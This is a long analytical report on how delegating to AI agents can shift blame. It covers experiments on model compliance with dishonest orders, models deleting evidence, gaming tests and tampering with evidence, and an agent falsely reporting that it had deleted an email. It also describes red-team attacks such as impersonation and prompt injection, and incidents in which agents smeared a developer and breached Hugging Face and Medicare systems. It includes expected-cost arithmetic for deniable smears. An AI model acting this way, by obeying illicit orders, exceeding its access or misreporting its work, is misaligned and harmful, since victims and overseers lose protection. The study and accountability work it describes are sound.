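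An AI system may protect a principal from blame less than a person does if the principal spells out the crime. Carro and Lagnado contrast their first story with an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human told another to do something wrong. Participants in that study generally treated the person who carried out the instruction as the cause. When an AI system followed the orders in Carro and Lagnado's story, participants treated the user as the cause instead. A likely reason is that a person can refuse, while participants may have seen the AI system as a tool under the user's control.

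Other studies also find that people sometimes blame machines. In Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?*, readers blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, report that people thought even basic AI assistants shared responsibility with their users, though they still strongly regarded the assistants as tools.

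### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish warns that human operators may also be blamed for failures of automated systems that they could hardly have prevented. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. If the company told an employee to glance over hundreds of an AI agent's posts a day and one contained the smear, the employee could be in this position.

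This is compatible with the finding that principals can hide behind machines, because the principal and the nearest human are often different people. A company could publicly blame the software while privately disciplining the employee, even if senior managers chose the software and decided how little checking to pay for. The employee would then be a "fall guy" like the one Oliver North described to Congress, but without having agreed to the role.

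Carro and Lagnado gave a new group of readers versions of their original stories with the roles reversed, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a human carried them out. Readers consistently considered the human more of a cause than the AI system, even for the same action that the AI system had performed in the original stories. But Feier and colleagues cite research in which people blamed a human who monitored an AI system less than one who worked alone. It is uncertain which reaction would be stronger in a large organisation, because none of these experiments has a company, a supervising employee and an AI agent in the same story.

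Carro and Lagnado found that people regarded the company that developed the AI system as an important cause of the harm, despite its distance from it. Mentioning the developer reduced the causal role people gave the user, but not the role they gave the AI system. An operator therefore has a reason to draw attention to the developer.

When people blame the software itself, they may want to punish someone but be unable to. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap". Feier and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why people in Arizona attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018.

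### How far the results carry

A dictator in Zurich stood to gain less than $10, before punishment, by choosing the unfair split. His victims could take money from him but could not investigate, demand an explanation or tell anyone else. He was assigned a delegate at random and could not brief or pay that person. A company that hires a fixer chooses, briefs and pays that person, and each of these actions gives observers a reason to blame the company more. The hacking stories involve a more serious wrong, but readers risked nothing by giving a harsh or lenient answer.

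The results for human intermediaries are still fairly strong evidence that delegation can reduce blame, because the effect appeared in several different games, persisted over ten rounds and appeared again in another country. They do not support a general estimate of its size. A company could not use a dictator's saving of two-thirds in a student game to predict how many customers it would keep. The evidence on machines is less settled. It gives some support to the idea that a principal gains by setting a goal and leaving the method open, but that result comes from people's responses to hypothetical cases.

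Formal responsibility can also outweigh these intuitions. The majority in the Iran-Contra inquiry held Reagan ultimately responsible for a diversion his subordinates had arranged, and eBay agreed to pay most of the settlement for harassment by its employees. Jurors have little discretion to shift the blame when a judge tells them that an employer answers for its employees' torts, but they have more when deciding whether a client authorised a smear or how much a company should pay in punitive damages.

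## How AI agents differ from human intermediaries

A principal needs an intermediary that can take the blame and is willing to do the job. The traces the intermediary leaves and its ability to give evidence later also matter. AI agents differ from people in all these respects, and some of the differences depend on whose computers run the underlying model. Some operators rent access from a provider that runs the model on its own machines and can therefore keep records and close the account. Others download a released model and run it on their own machines, without a provider.

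| | Employee | Outside contractor | AI agent on a provider's model | AI agent on the operator's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | May refuse an improper order or water it down | The same, but a client can look for someone willing | High in many models, though some refuse | The operator can pick a compliant model and remove its refusals |
| Discretion | Understands hints and knows the firm | Chooses the methods | Fills in the method from the goal, and may follow a stranger's instructions | The same |
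| Records | The firm's e-mails and files, and the employee's own copies | Invoices and files outside the client's control | The operator's logs and the provider's records | Whatever logs the operator keeps |
| Ability to testify | Yes | Yes | No, but its logs may be evidence | No, and the operator holds the logs |
| Assets | Usually modest | From none to a large insurance policy | None | None |
| Exposure to punishment | Dismissal, damages, prison | Lost business, damages, prison | None, though the provider can cut it off | None |
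| Cost of copying | Hiring and training another person | Finding and paying another firm | Usage fees | Computing equipment and electricity |

An intermediary who faces prison has a reason to give evidence against whoever hired him. Oliver North, for example, stopped protecting his superiors once he was in legal danger. Nobody can threaten an AI agent with prison, so its operator need not fear that it will give evidence against them to save itself.

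Logs can partly replace testimony. They would show that someone at the company typed "reduce criticism", when, and from which account, but not what that person had in mind. An employee could tell a court how the manager sounded when she said that somebody ought to deal with the critic, and what he took her to mean.

Adding another AI agent costs very little, whereas a second human fixer costs about as much as the first and is one more person who might talk. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports that an experiment with 420 teams of AI agents cost $51.08 in model fees, or about 12 cents a team. The tasks were short, but writing a smear is also a short task.

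### Cheating on a die roll

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) provides the fullest comparison of human and machine obedience. The study used a die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants in the United States watched ten rolls on a screen and reported each result for one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

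In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it. The groups that used the program instructed it in different ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
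| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the die showed a two, while people who turned the dial towards profit never had to mention lying. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. The dial therefore gives people a kind of deniability even when nobody else is questioning them.

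The 15% figure should be read with care because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who moved it by a single notch counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. They also held in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

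People instruct most AI agents in words rather than by setting a dial. In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human and once for an AI model. Participants reported that about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly rise when the recipient was a machine. In a later experiment on tax, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, intending the machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for the human.

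Vagueness, then, seems to weaken people's scruples more than the machine does. The participants who wrote instructions had to say how to report the rolls, which left them less room to be vague. The goal "reduce criticism" is also in plain language, but it is vague, which makes it more like the dial than like those instructions.

The larger difference was in how often people and GPT-4 followed the instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned a bonus for doing as the writer wished, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people complied with 42% of requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 93%. The gap remained when people received instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received those written for people, so the wording did not cause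 it. In a further test of four models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%.

The tax experiment shows that human intermediaries may resist an instruction by carrying out only part of it. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26% of the human intermediaries and 61% of the machines obeyed. In both groups, 35% refused outright and declared everything. The rest, 39% of the people and 4% of the machines, declared part of the income.

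### Guardrails and who adds them

Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding short warnings, or guardrails. The three warnings were a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a statement that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the participant's message.

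In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six guardrail combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating under five of them and stopped only when the flat prohibition came at the end of the participant's message. The same prohibition in the same position was also the most effective guardrail in the tax task. A principal who hopes for dishonest results has no reason to add such a sentence, so someone else would have to attach it to his messages. It would also have to name the specific form of cheating in advance.

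### Later models

All four models are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models on a fictional crime in January 2026. Each model played an AI agent that monitored staff messages at a financial firm, with orders to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee who had found evidence of fraud went to meet the chief executive, then wrote that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent that he had taken care of the man permanently and wanted the employee's messages deleted.

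Over ten runs each, 12 models deleted the evidence at least half the time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while its GPT-5.2 tried to summon help every time. The test used a single, melodramatic story, so the exact rates mean little, but the differences between models matter because a principal can try an improper order on several models and keep the one that obeys. Sounding out several employees this way would create several witnesses. Köbis and colleagues found that principals who could see past reports preferred dishonest intermediaries, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

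Some newer models cheat without being told to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models did a task in which the tests that measured success contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models, made by Anthropic, followed the specification. The other five pursued the measured goal in 88% of comparable runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying which should take priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* found a similar split. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 98% of cases after a message from a dishonest fellow AI agent and in 45% after a message from an honest one.

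Gaming a test is very different from defaming someone, but these results suggest that with some models a principal may get misconduct just by setting a measurable target and saying nothing about the method. They also suggest a way to investigate such a principal. An investigator can't rerun an employee's decision to see whether a clear prohibition would have stopped him, but one who still has access to the model could give it the same goal a hundred times, with and without a sentence forbidding false statements, and count the smears. If the sentence nearly always prevented them, the company would have to explain why it left out such a simple precaution.

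Laboratory tests may make models look better behaved than they are. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated modestly more with misuse when researchers suppressed internal signs that it recognised a test, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

### Reporting the operator

An AI agent may also expose its operator. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarising and logging confidential company documents. Half the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicines. The models could send e-mail but were not asked to report anything to outsiders.

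On average, the AI agents contacted regulators, journalists or the police in 13.0% of runs where the documents showed wrongdoing. They also did so in 2.8% of runs where the documents showed none, so an honest operator faces some risk of a false report. Rates varied widely between models. Google's Gemma 3 contacted outsiders in 43.4% of the wrongdoing runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in 0.3% of all its runs. The agents also tampered with evidence in 32.2% of the wrongdoing runs.

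An operator with its own copy of a model can reduce the risk that the model will report wrongdoing to outsiders. Keluskar and colleagues also tested "abliterated" models, which are altered to remove the internal pattern that produces refusals. Outside reporting in the wrongdoing runs fell from 27.5% to 0.3% for a Mistral model and from 43.4% to 6.9% for Gemma, but hardly changed for a Llama model. A provider's ordinary customers cannot alter a model this way, which is one reason a principal with something to hide might prefer to run one on its own machines.

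People who report their employers usually have much more to lose than AI agents do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it examined had acted for apparently moral reasons, often despite fear of retaliation. The study covered only people who spoke up, so it doesn't show how many others stayed silent. An employer can threaten a person into silence, but to silence an AI agent it has to change the software or take away the agent's e-mail account.

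### Obeying the wrong person

An intermediary that readily obeys its principal may obey other people too. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. Each agent had an operator, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on its own virtual computer.

Many of the attacks needed only conversation. One AI agent, called Ash, gave a list of 124 e-mails to a researcher who was not its operator, and most of them had nothing to do with him. Another researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's operator. In their existing channel, Ash detected the impersonation because his account number had not changed. In a new private channel, however, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access.

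A third attack was harder to detect. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" and keep a link to it in memory, but the document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it. He later added "holidays" with their own rules. Ash followed these rules by trying to get other AI agents to shut down. It also removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned.

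The attack most like the smear against the company's critic came after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as the operator told Ash that a named person was planning violence and asked it to warn others. Ash e-mailed the accusation to its whole mailing list, and worried recipients began replying within minutes.

The AI agents resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an e-mail's sender or alter stored messages, and they recognised hostile instructions hidden in an image and in encoded text. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in an early, permissive system, so their cases show what can happen but not how often.

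An AI agent's model receives its operator's instructions and the e-mails and web pages it reads as a single stream of text, with no reliable marker of who has authority. An outsider can therefore plant instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues consider this weakness a structural feature of such systems, which an ordinary software update is unlikely to remove.

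The experiment also gives a reason to distrust an AI agent's own account of events. Ash reported that it had destroyed a secret e-mail by resetting its mail program, but its operator found the e-mail still in the online mailbox.

### "It was hijacked"

If the company's AI agent publishes the false accusation, the company may say that a stranger hijacked it, and this could well be true. To get an employee to post the smear, a stranger would have to persuade, deceive or bribe him, and the employee could describe the stranger afterwards. With an AI agent, a paragraph on a web page might be enough. The stranger would then have wronged both the company and the critic, but the critic could still ask why the company had given the power to publish to a system that was so easy to hijack.

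Hijacking is also a convenient defence, because AI agents are well known to be vulnerable to it and any operator can claim it happened. A manager could even stage the hijacking by writing to the AI agent from a new account, or by planting the instruction on a page it was about to read. The log would then show an order from an apparent outsider. A company that left its AI agent open to instructions from strangers would have this explanation ready without staging anything, much as a state does when it hires criminals.

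Proof that hijacking is possible is weak evidence that it happened. If the company's story is true, the records should contain a specific message that arrived before the smear and asked for it. The choice of victim also matters, because a stranger who hijacked the AI agent would be more likely to steal data or money than to attack someone the company disliked, unless he wanted to embarrass the company. It would also help the company if it had stopped the AI agent, corrected the posts and preserved the logs as soon as it learned of the smear.

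A provider's records may help an innocent company at this point, because the company could not have edited them. A company that ran the model on its own machines can offer only its own logs, which the critic has little reason to trust. Even good logs might contain only a link, as in Ash's case, and the hijacker could have changed the linked document since.

### Control against exposure with an obedient intermediary

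In the earlier calculation, exposure cost the principal 100 units, an intermediary who went astray cost it 40, and the act was worth 35.

Now suppose that an AI agent misbehaves only one time in ten, even under loose direction, and that a provider's logs raise the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.5. These numbers are assumptions, like those in the original example, and none of the experiments measured them.

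| Intermediary, loosely directed | Chance of exposure | Chance of going astray | Expected cost | Value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 + 20 = 30 | +5 |
| AI agent, no outside records | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 + 4 = 14 | +21 |
| AI agent, provider's logs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 + 4 = 54 | −19 |

Without outside records, the principal no longer has to choose between control and deniability, because it gets the reliability of tight direction without writing incriminating orders. If the provider keeps logs, the act stops being worthwhile, even though the AI agent is just as obedient. The principal breaks even at a 0.31 chance of exposure, where the expected cost (31 + 4) equals the value of the act.

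Köbis and colleagues also expect that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. But a log raises the chance of exposure only if someone thinks to ask for it, can find out which provider holds it and gets it before the provider deletes it. If victims rarely manage this, the chance of exposure for the provider's customer could be much closer to 0.1 than to 0.5.

AI agents may also be less obedient than assumed. If refusals, hijackings and misread goals made the AI agent depart from the principal's wishes half the time, a principal without outside records would lose 30 units, the same as with the human. Reports to outsiders would hurt the principal more, because they also increase exposure. An AI agent that exposed its operator as often as Gemma reported wrongdoing would make the act unprofitable even without any provider's logs.

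Cheap copying works in the principal's favour. Suppose the principal orders three smears through a provider's model. Each is worth 35 units and has an independent 0.5 chance of exposure, and nobody discovers any of them until all three are done. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. If exposure costs 100 units regardless of the number of smears, and each smear also costs 4 units, the expected cost is 87.5 + (3 × 4) = 99.5 units. The three smears are worth 105 units, so the principal would gain 5.5 by ordering them, though it would lose 19 by ordering only one. If it had to pay 100 units for each smear exposed, it would lose 57 by ordering three.

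## How responsibility was established in four incidents of 2025 and 2026

Four incidents show how much providers' records have helped to identify who was behind an AI agent. In two of them, the operators hid. In the other two, the operator was OpenAI, which was testing its own models and did not know what its agents had done. The victims could not tell who was behind the intrusions in either case.

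### Operators who hid

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small code improvement to the project. Shambaugh could see that the account belonged to an AI agent and rejected the code, because Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then published an article about him on its own blog, dated 11 February. According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the article accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition, and presented invented details as fact.

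Shambaugh easily discovered the attack because the AI agent answered his rejection with a link to it, as Willison (2026) reported at the time. He already knew that the author was software but not who ran it, and for several days nobody came forward as its operator.

Shambaugh first checked when MJ Rathbun had been active on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work. The public data showed that the account had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours into that stretch. No person keeps such hours, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence that nobody had told the software to attack him, and it did not help identify the operator. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by posting an agreed key on one of the AI agent's accounts.

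About six days after the article appeared, the operator anonymously posted a statement on the AI agent's blog. This showed that they controlled the blog, but the rest of the statement is hard to check. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software, and said they had supervised it very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. One clause, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

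The operator also published the file of standing instructions that gave the AI agent its character. It contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Call things out", but no order to attack anyone. The AI agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Even an honest operator might therefore be unable to say how much of the AI agent's behaviour came from their own instructions.

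Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the AI agent wrote and published the article without its operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI agent. The long posts support the first explanation, because they came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style differs from the operator's. The AI agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have been less likely to arrange. However, the operator could have invented the file and could have messaged the AI agent at any point in the 59 hours. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the AI agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The objection is fair, because the only account of what the operator typed comes from the operator, who looks better if the AI agent acted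 alone.

A model provider's logs might have settled the matter, but the operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see all of the AI agent's activity. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity and location but did not share them because he did not want a witch hunt. The agent has stopped work on GitHub, and no named person has answered for the article.

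A second wrong in the same affair ended differently. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error in a statement within days. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers who commented on the statement knew whom to complain to.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that hackers it calls GTG-1002 were using it to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers got into a handful of them. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).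 It told the public on 13 November.

Anthropic had little doubt that people were directing the operation, although it estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans picked the targets and approved the important steps, including what data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). It was therefore clear that the campaign served the purposes of the people directing it, whereas in Shambaugh's case the software's independence may have obscured whose purpose it served. Anthropic still had to find out who those people were and whom they worked for.

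Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its full report does not give the reasons. Klein gave some of them to CyberScoop. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier hackers whom investigators had linked to the Chinese state, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

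Office hours and holidays are weak evidence on their own, since anyone who wanted to implicate China could follow a Chinese work schedule. The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it without the data, and it depends on the earlier attributions being correct. Klein described nothing that would distinguish ministry staff from a hired contractor, and that distinction matters to whether China is legally responsible.

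China rejected the accusation. An embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, called it "unfounded speculation" (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*), and the foreign ministry complained that Anthropic had offered no evidence (Washington Examiner, *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*). Fox Business also noted that no independent agency had yet confirmed Anthropic's conclusion.

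Some security specialists had a similar complaint. Investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that others can search their own records for the same intruder, but Anthropic published none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that organisations therefore could not tell whether they too had been victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Without access to them, the public still has to take the attribution on trust.

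Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, found the hackers' choice of Claude odd, because Chinese state hackers have models of their own and an American provider was likely to notice them. She concluded that they "did want to be seen", as a message to Washington. Her guess resembles Carson's account of covert action as a signal to a rival, but it assumes the hackers foresaw that Anthropic would catch them. They may have preferred Claude and underestimated how closely Anthropic was watching. Either way, they lost their accounts, and Anthropic named no individual who could be taken to court.

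### An operator that did not know

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into its systems. According to Dubach, a blogger who went through the company's report, the first recovered action took place on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know which model powered the system. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, an unusually full record of an intrusion, but still could not say whose agents they were.

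Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the victim. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's models for help against the attack, but the models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The AI agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been evaluating them and had not noticed that they had attacked another company. When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI had not yet asked whether it was responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates this enquiry to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates it to 16 July.

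On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. OpenAI investigated and found that its AI agents held some Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. According to Willison, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

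The two investigations converged four days after Hugging Face's announcement, which is fast for a cyberattack. This happened because OpenAI made contact for an unrelated reason, to get a security hole closed. It could have happened much sooner. The activity that led to the breach began in May, according to Fortune, and OpenAI conceded that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

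Identifying the models responsible took longer. In July OpenAI named one model and mentioned an unreleased one, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a "combination" that might include others. On 26 August OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identified two models and attributed most of the intrusion to the internal research model. This detail mattered more to safety researchers than to Hugging Face, which by then knew to ask OpenAI for an explanation.

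OpenAI explained the incident in a statement, calling it a "warning shot" and promising tighter controls, including more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but The Record wrote that the incident would still raise questions about liability and disclosure.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its old records for similar episodes and found one that nobody had reported. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an AI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the data consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names,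 and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November set out what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

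By Australian dates, 83 days passed between the access and the e-mail. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to learn what its AI agent had done, then at least 29 more to tell the victim. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is reasonable for an operator to check the facts before reporting a break-in, but that does not require a month of silence. OpenAI later reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

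The documents also show that the government, like OpenAI, wanted to control the news. A minister's staff worried that the company would disclose the breach before the government was ready, and the chief information security officer at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. If the government had wanted to keep the breach secret, the public might not have learned of it, even though the victim knew exactly who was responsible.

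Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear. Kwon said that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even if it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

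In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the AI agents' dealings with three other Australian websites appeared normal and involved only public information. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public. A government task force is considering whether anyone broke the law, and ministers want AI safety legislation in 2027.

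### Records and admissions

| Incident | Who noticed | Who identified the source | Evidence | Time taken | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | The victim, at once | The operator, anonymously | The operator's statement and control of the blog, plus public activity data | About 6 days to the statement; no name yet | Nobody by name |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, the provider | Anthropic | Usage records, compared with earlier hacking groups | 10 days to map the operation, about 2 months to the public accusation | Nobody; China denies involvement |
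| Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI, the operator and provider | OpenAI's internal records, matched with the victim's | 4 days from the victim's announcement | OpenAI, with an admission and a report |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI | OpenAI's records of old test runs | Up to 54 days to find, 83 to tell the victim | OpenAI, with an apology in parliament |

In every case, the source became known through a provider's records or because the operator came forward. The Medicare breach is the clearest example. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so it had no reason to look for a culprit until OpenAI wrote to it. The agency then knew what to search for in its own logs to check whether the AI agent had done more than the company admitted.

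In the Hugging Face incident, the victim's own work mattered more. Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the attack, and its answer about the credentials let OpenAI connect the two investigations. OpenAI was both operator and provider, so both routes to the source ran through it, and no outside provider held a second copy of the records. The victims therefore depended on the responsible party to read its own logs and report what it found. OpenAI did so, but another operator with the same records could have stayed silent.

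The GTG-1002 case fits only in part. Anthropic discovered the accounts and the campaign through its own records, and no victim appears to have reported the campaign first. But to link the accounts to a government, Anthropic needed knowledge of earlier hacking groups that its usage logs could not supply. The logs also covered only what the hackers did with Claude, so they would have missed any part of the campaign that used another company's model.

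Shambaugh's case fits least well. The operator came forward with a story and a partial set of instructions but did not say who they were. GitHub and the model providers may hold account records that would reveal more, but Shambaugh had only public data. The clues he chose not to publish suggest that an outsider can sometimes narrow down who a careless operator is without private records. He did not follow them up publicly, so nobody can tell whether they would have led to a name.

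Records are also of little use until someone examines them. OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare breach from the day it happened, but found that evidence only after a different victim had made the news. It told the Australian inquiry that it had since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its AI agents. To find these incidents, it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few operators could afford such a search, and OpenAI might not have begun one without a scandal.

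These four incidents cannot be used to estimate the chance of exposure, which the earlier calculation had to assume. They are known because a victim, a provider or an operator spoke up, and nobody can count the cases in which all three stayed silent or never noticed. If a principal ran an obedient model on its own machines under an invented name and ignored any appeal to come forward, the victim would be in the same position as Shambaugh in the first week, with a precise record of when the AI agent was active but no one to hold responsible.

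## Tracing an AI agent to its operator

The victim of an AI agent usually knows what the agent did but not who ran it. The company's critic has the false posts, the times they appeared and the invented name. If the operator rented its model from a provider, the provider has the text of each call to the model, the time of the call and the account that made it. But the provider doesn't see what the operator's software did with the model's answers, so it may not know that anyone published a smear. Neither the critic nor the provider can connect the posts to the account without the other's evidence.

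Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to combine the two. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim stopped before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They accept that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders, and that human attackers create the same difficulty. They are concerned about volume, because each investigation needs records and permissions from several organisations, and AI agents may cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

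### Planting a marker

The procedure needs an authority that providers trust, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. Suppose the AI agent that smeared the critic also replies to readers' messages. The authority sends it a message containing distinctive content as a marker and notes the time. When the AI agent passes the message to its model, the marker enters the provider's log. The authority then sends the marker and a short time window to every participating provider. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match. The provider can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the authority a list of candidates to investigate.

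An AI agent that doesn't accept messages is harder to mark. The authority has to predict which website or computer the agent will visit next and leave the marker there. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the marker, so the provider has no marker to find.

The AI agent must also still be running, because if it posted the smear and stopped, it will not read anything the authority writes. A provider that keeps its models' output could search for the wording of the smear instead, but the operator may have edited the text or published it long after the model wrote it.

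A marker can be as simple as an invented reference code in a customer's message. If the code reaches the model unchanged, the provider can find it with an ordinary text search. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in a conversation or in a practice website's responses. But a code may not reach the model intact, because speech recognition may mishear it or the AI agent may leave it out when summarising a web page. An operator who is trying to hide can also remove the code, so exact text works best against careless operators.

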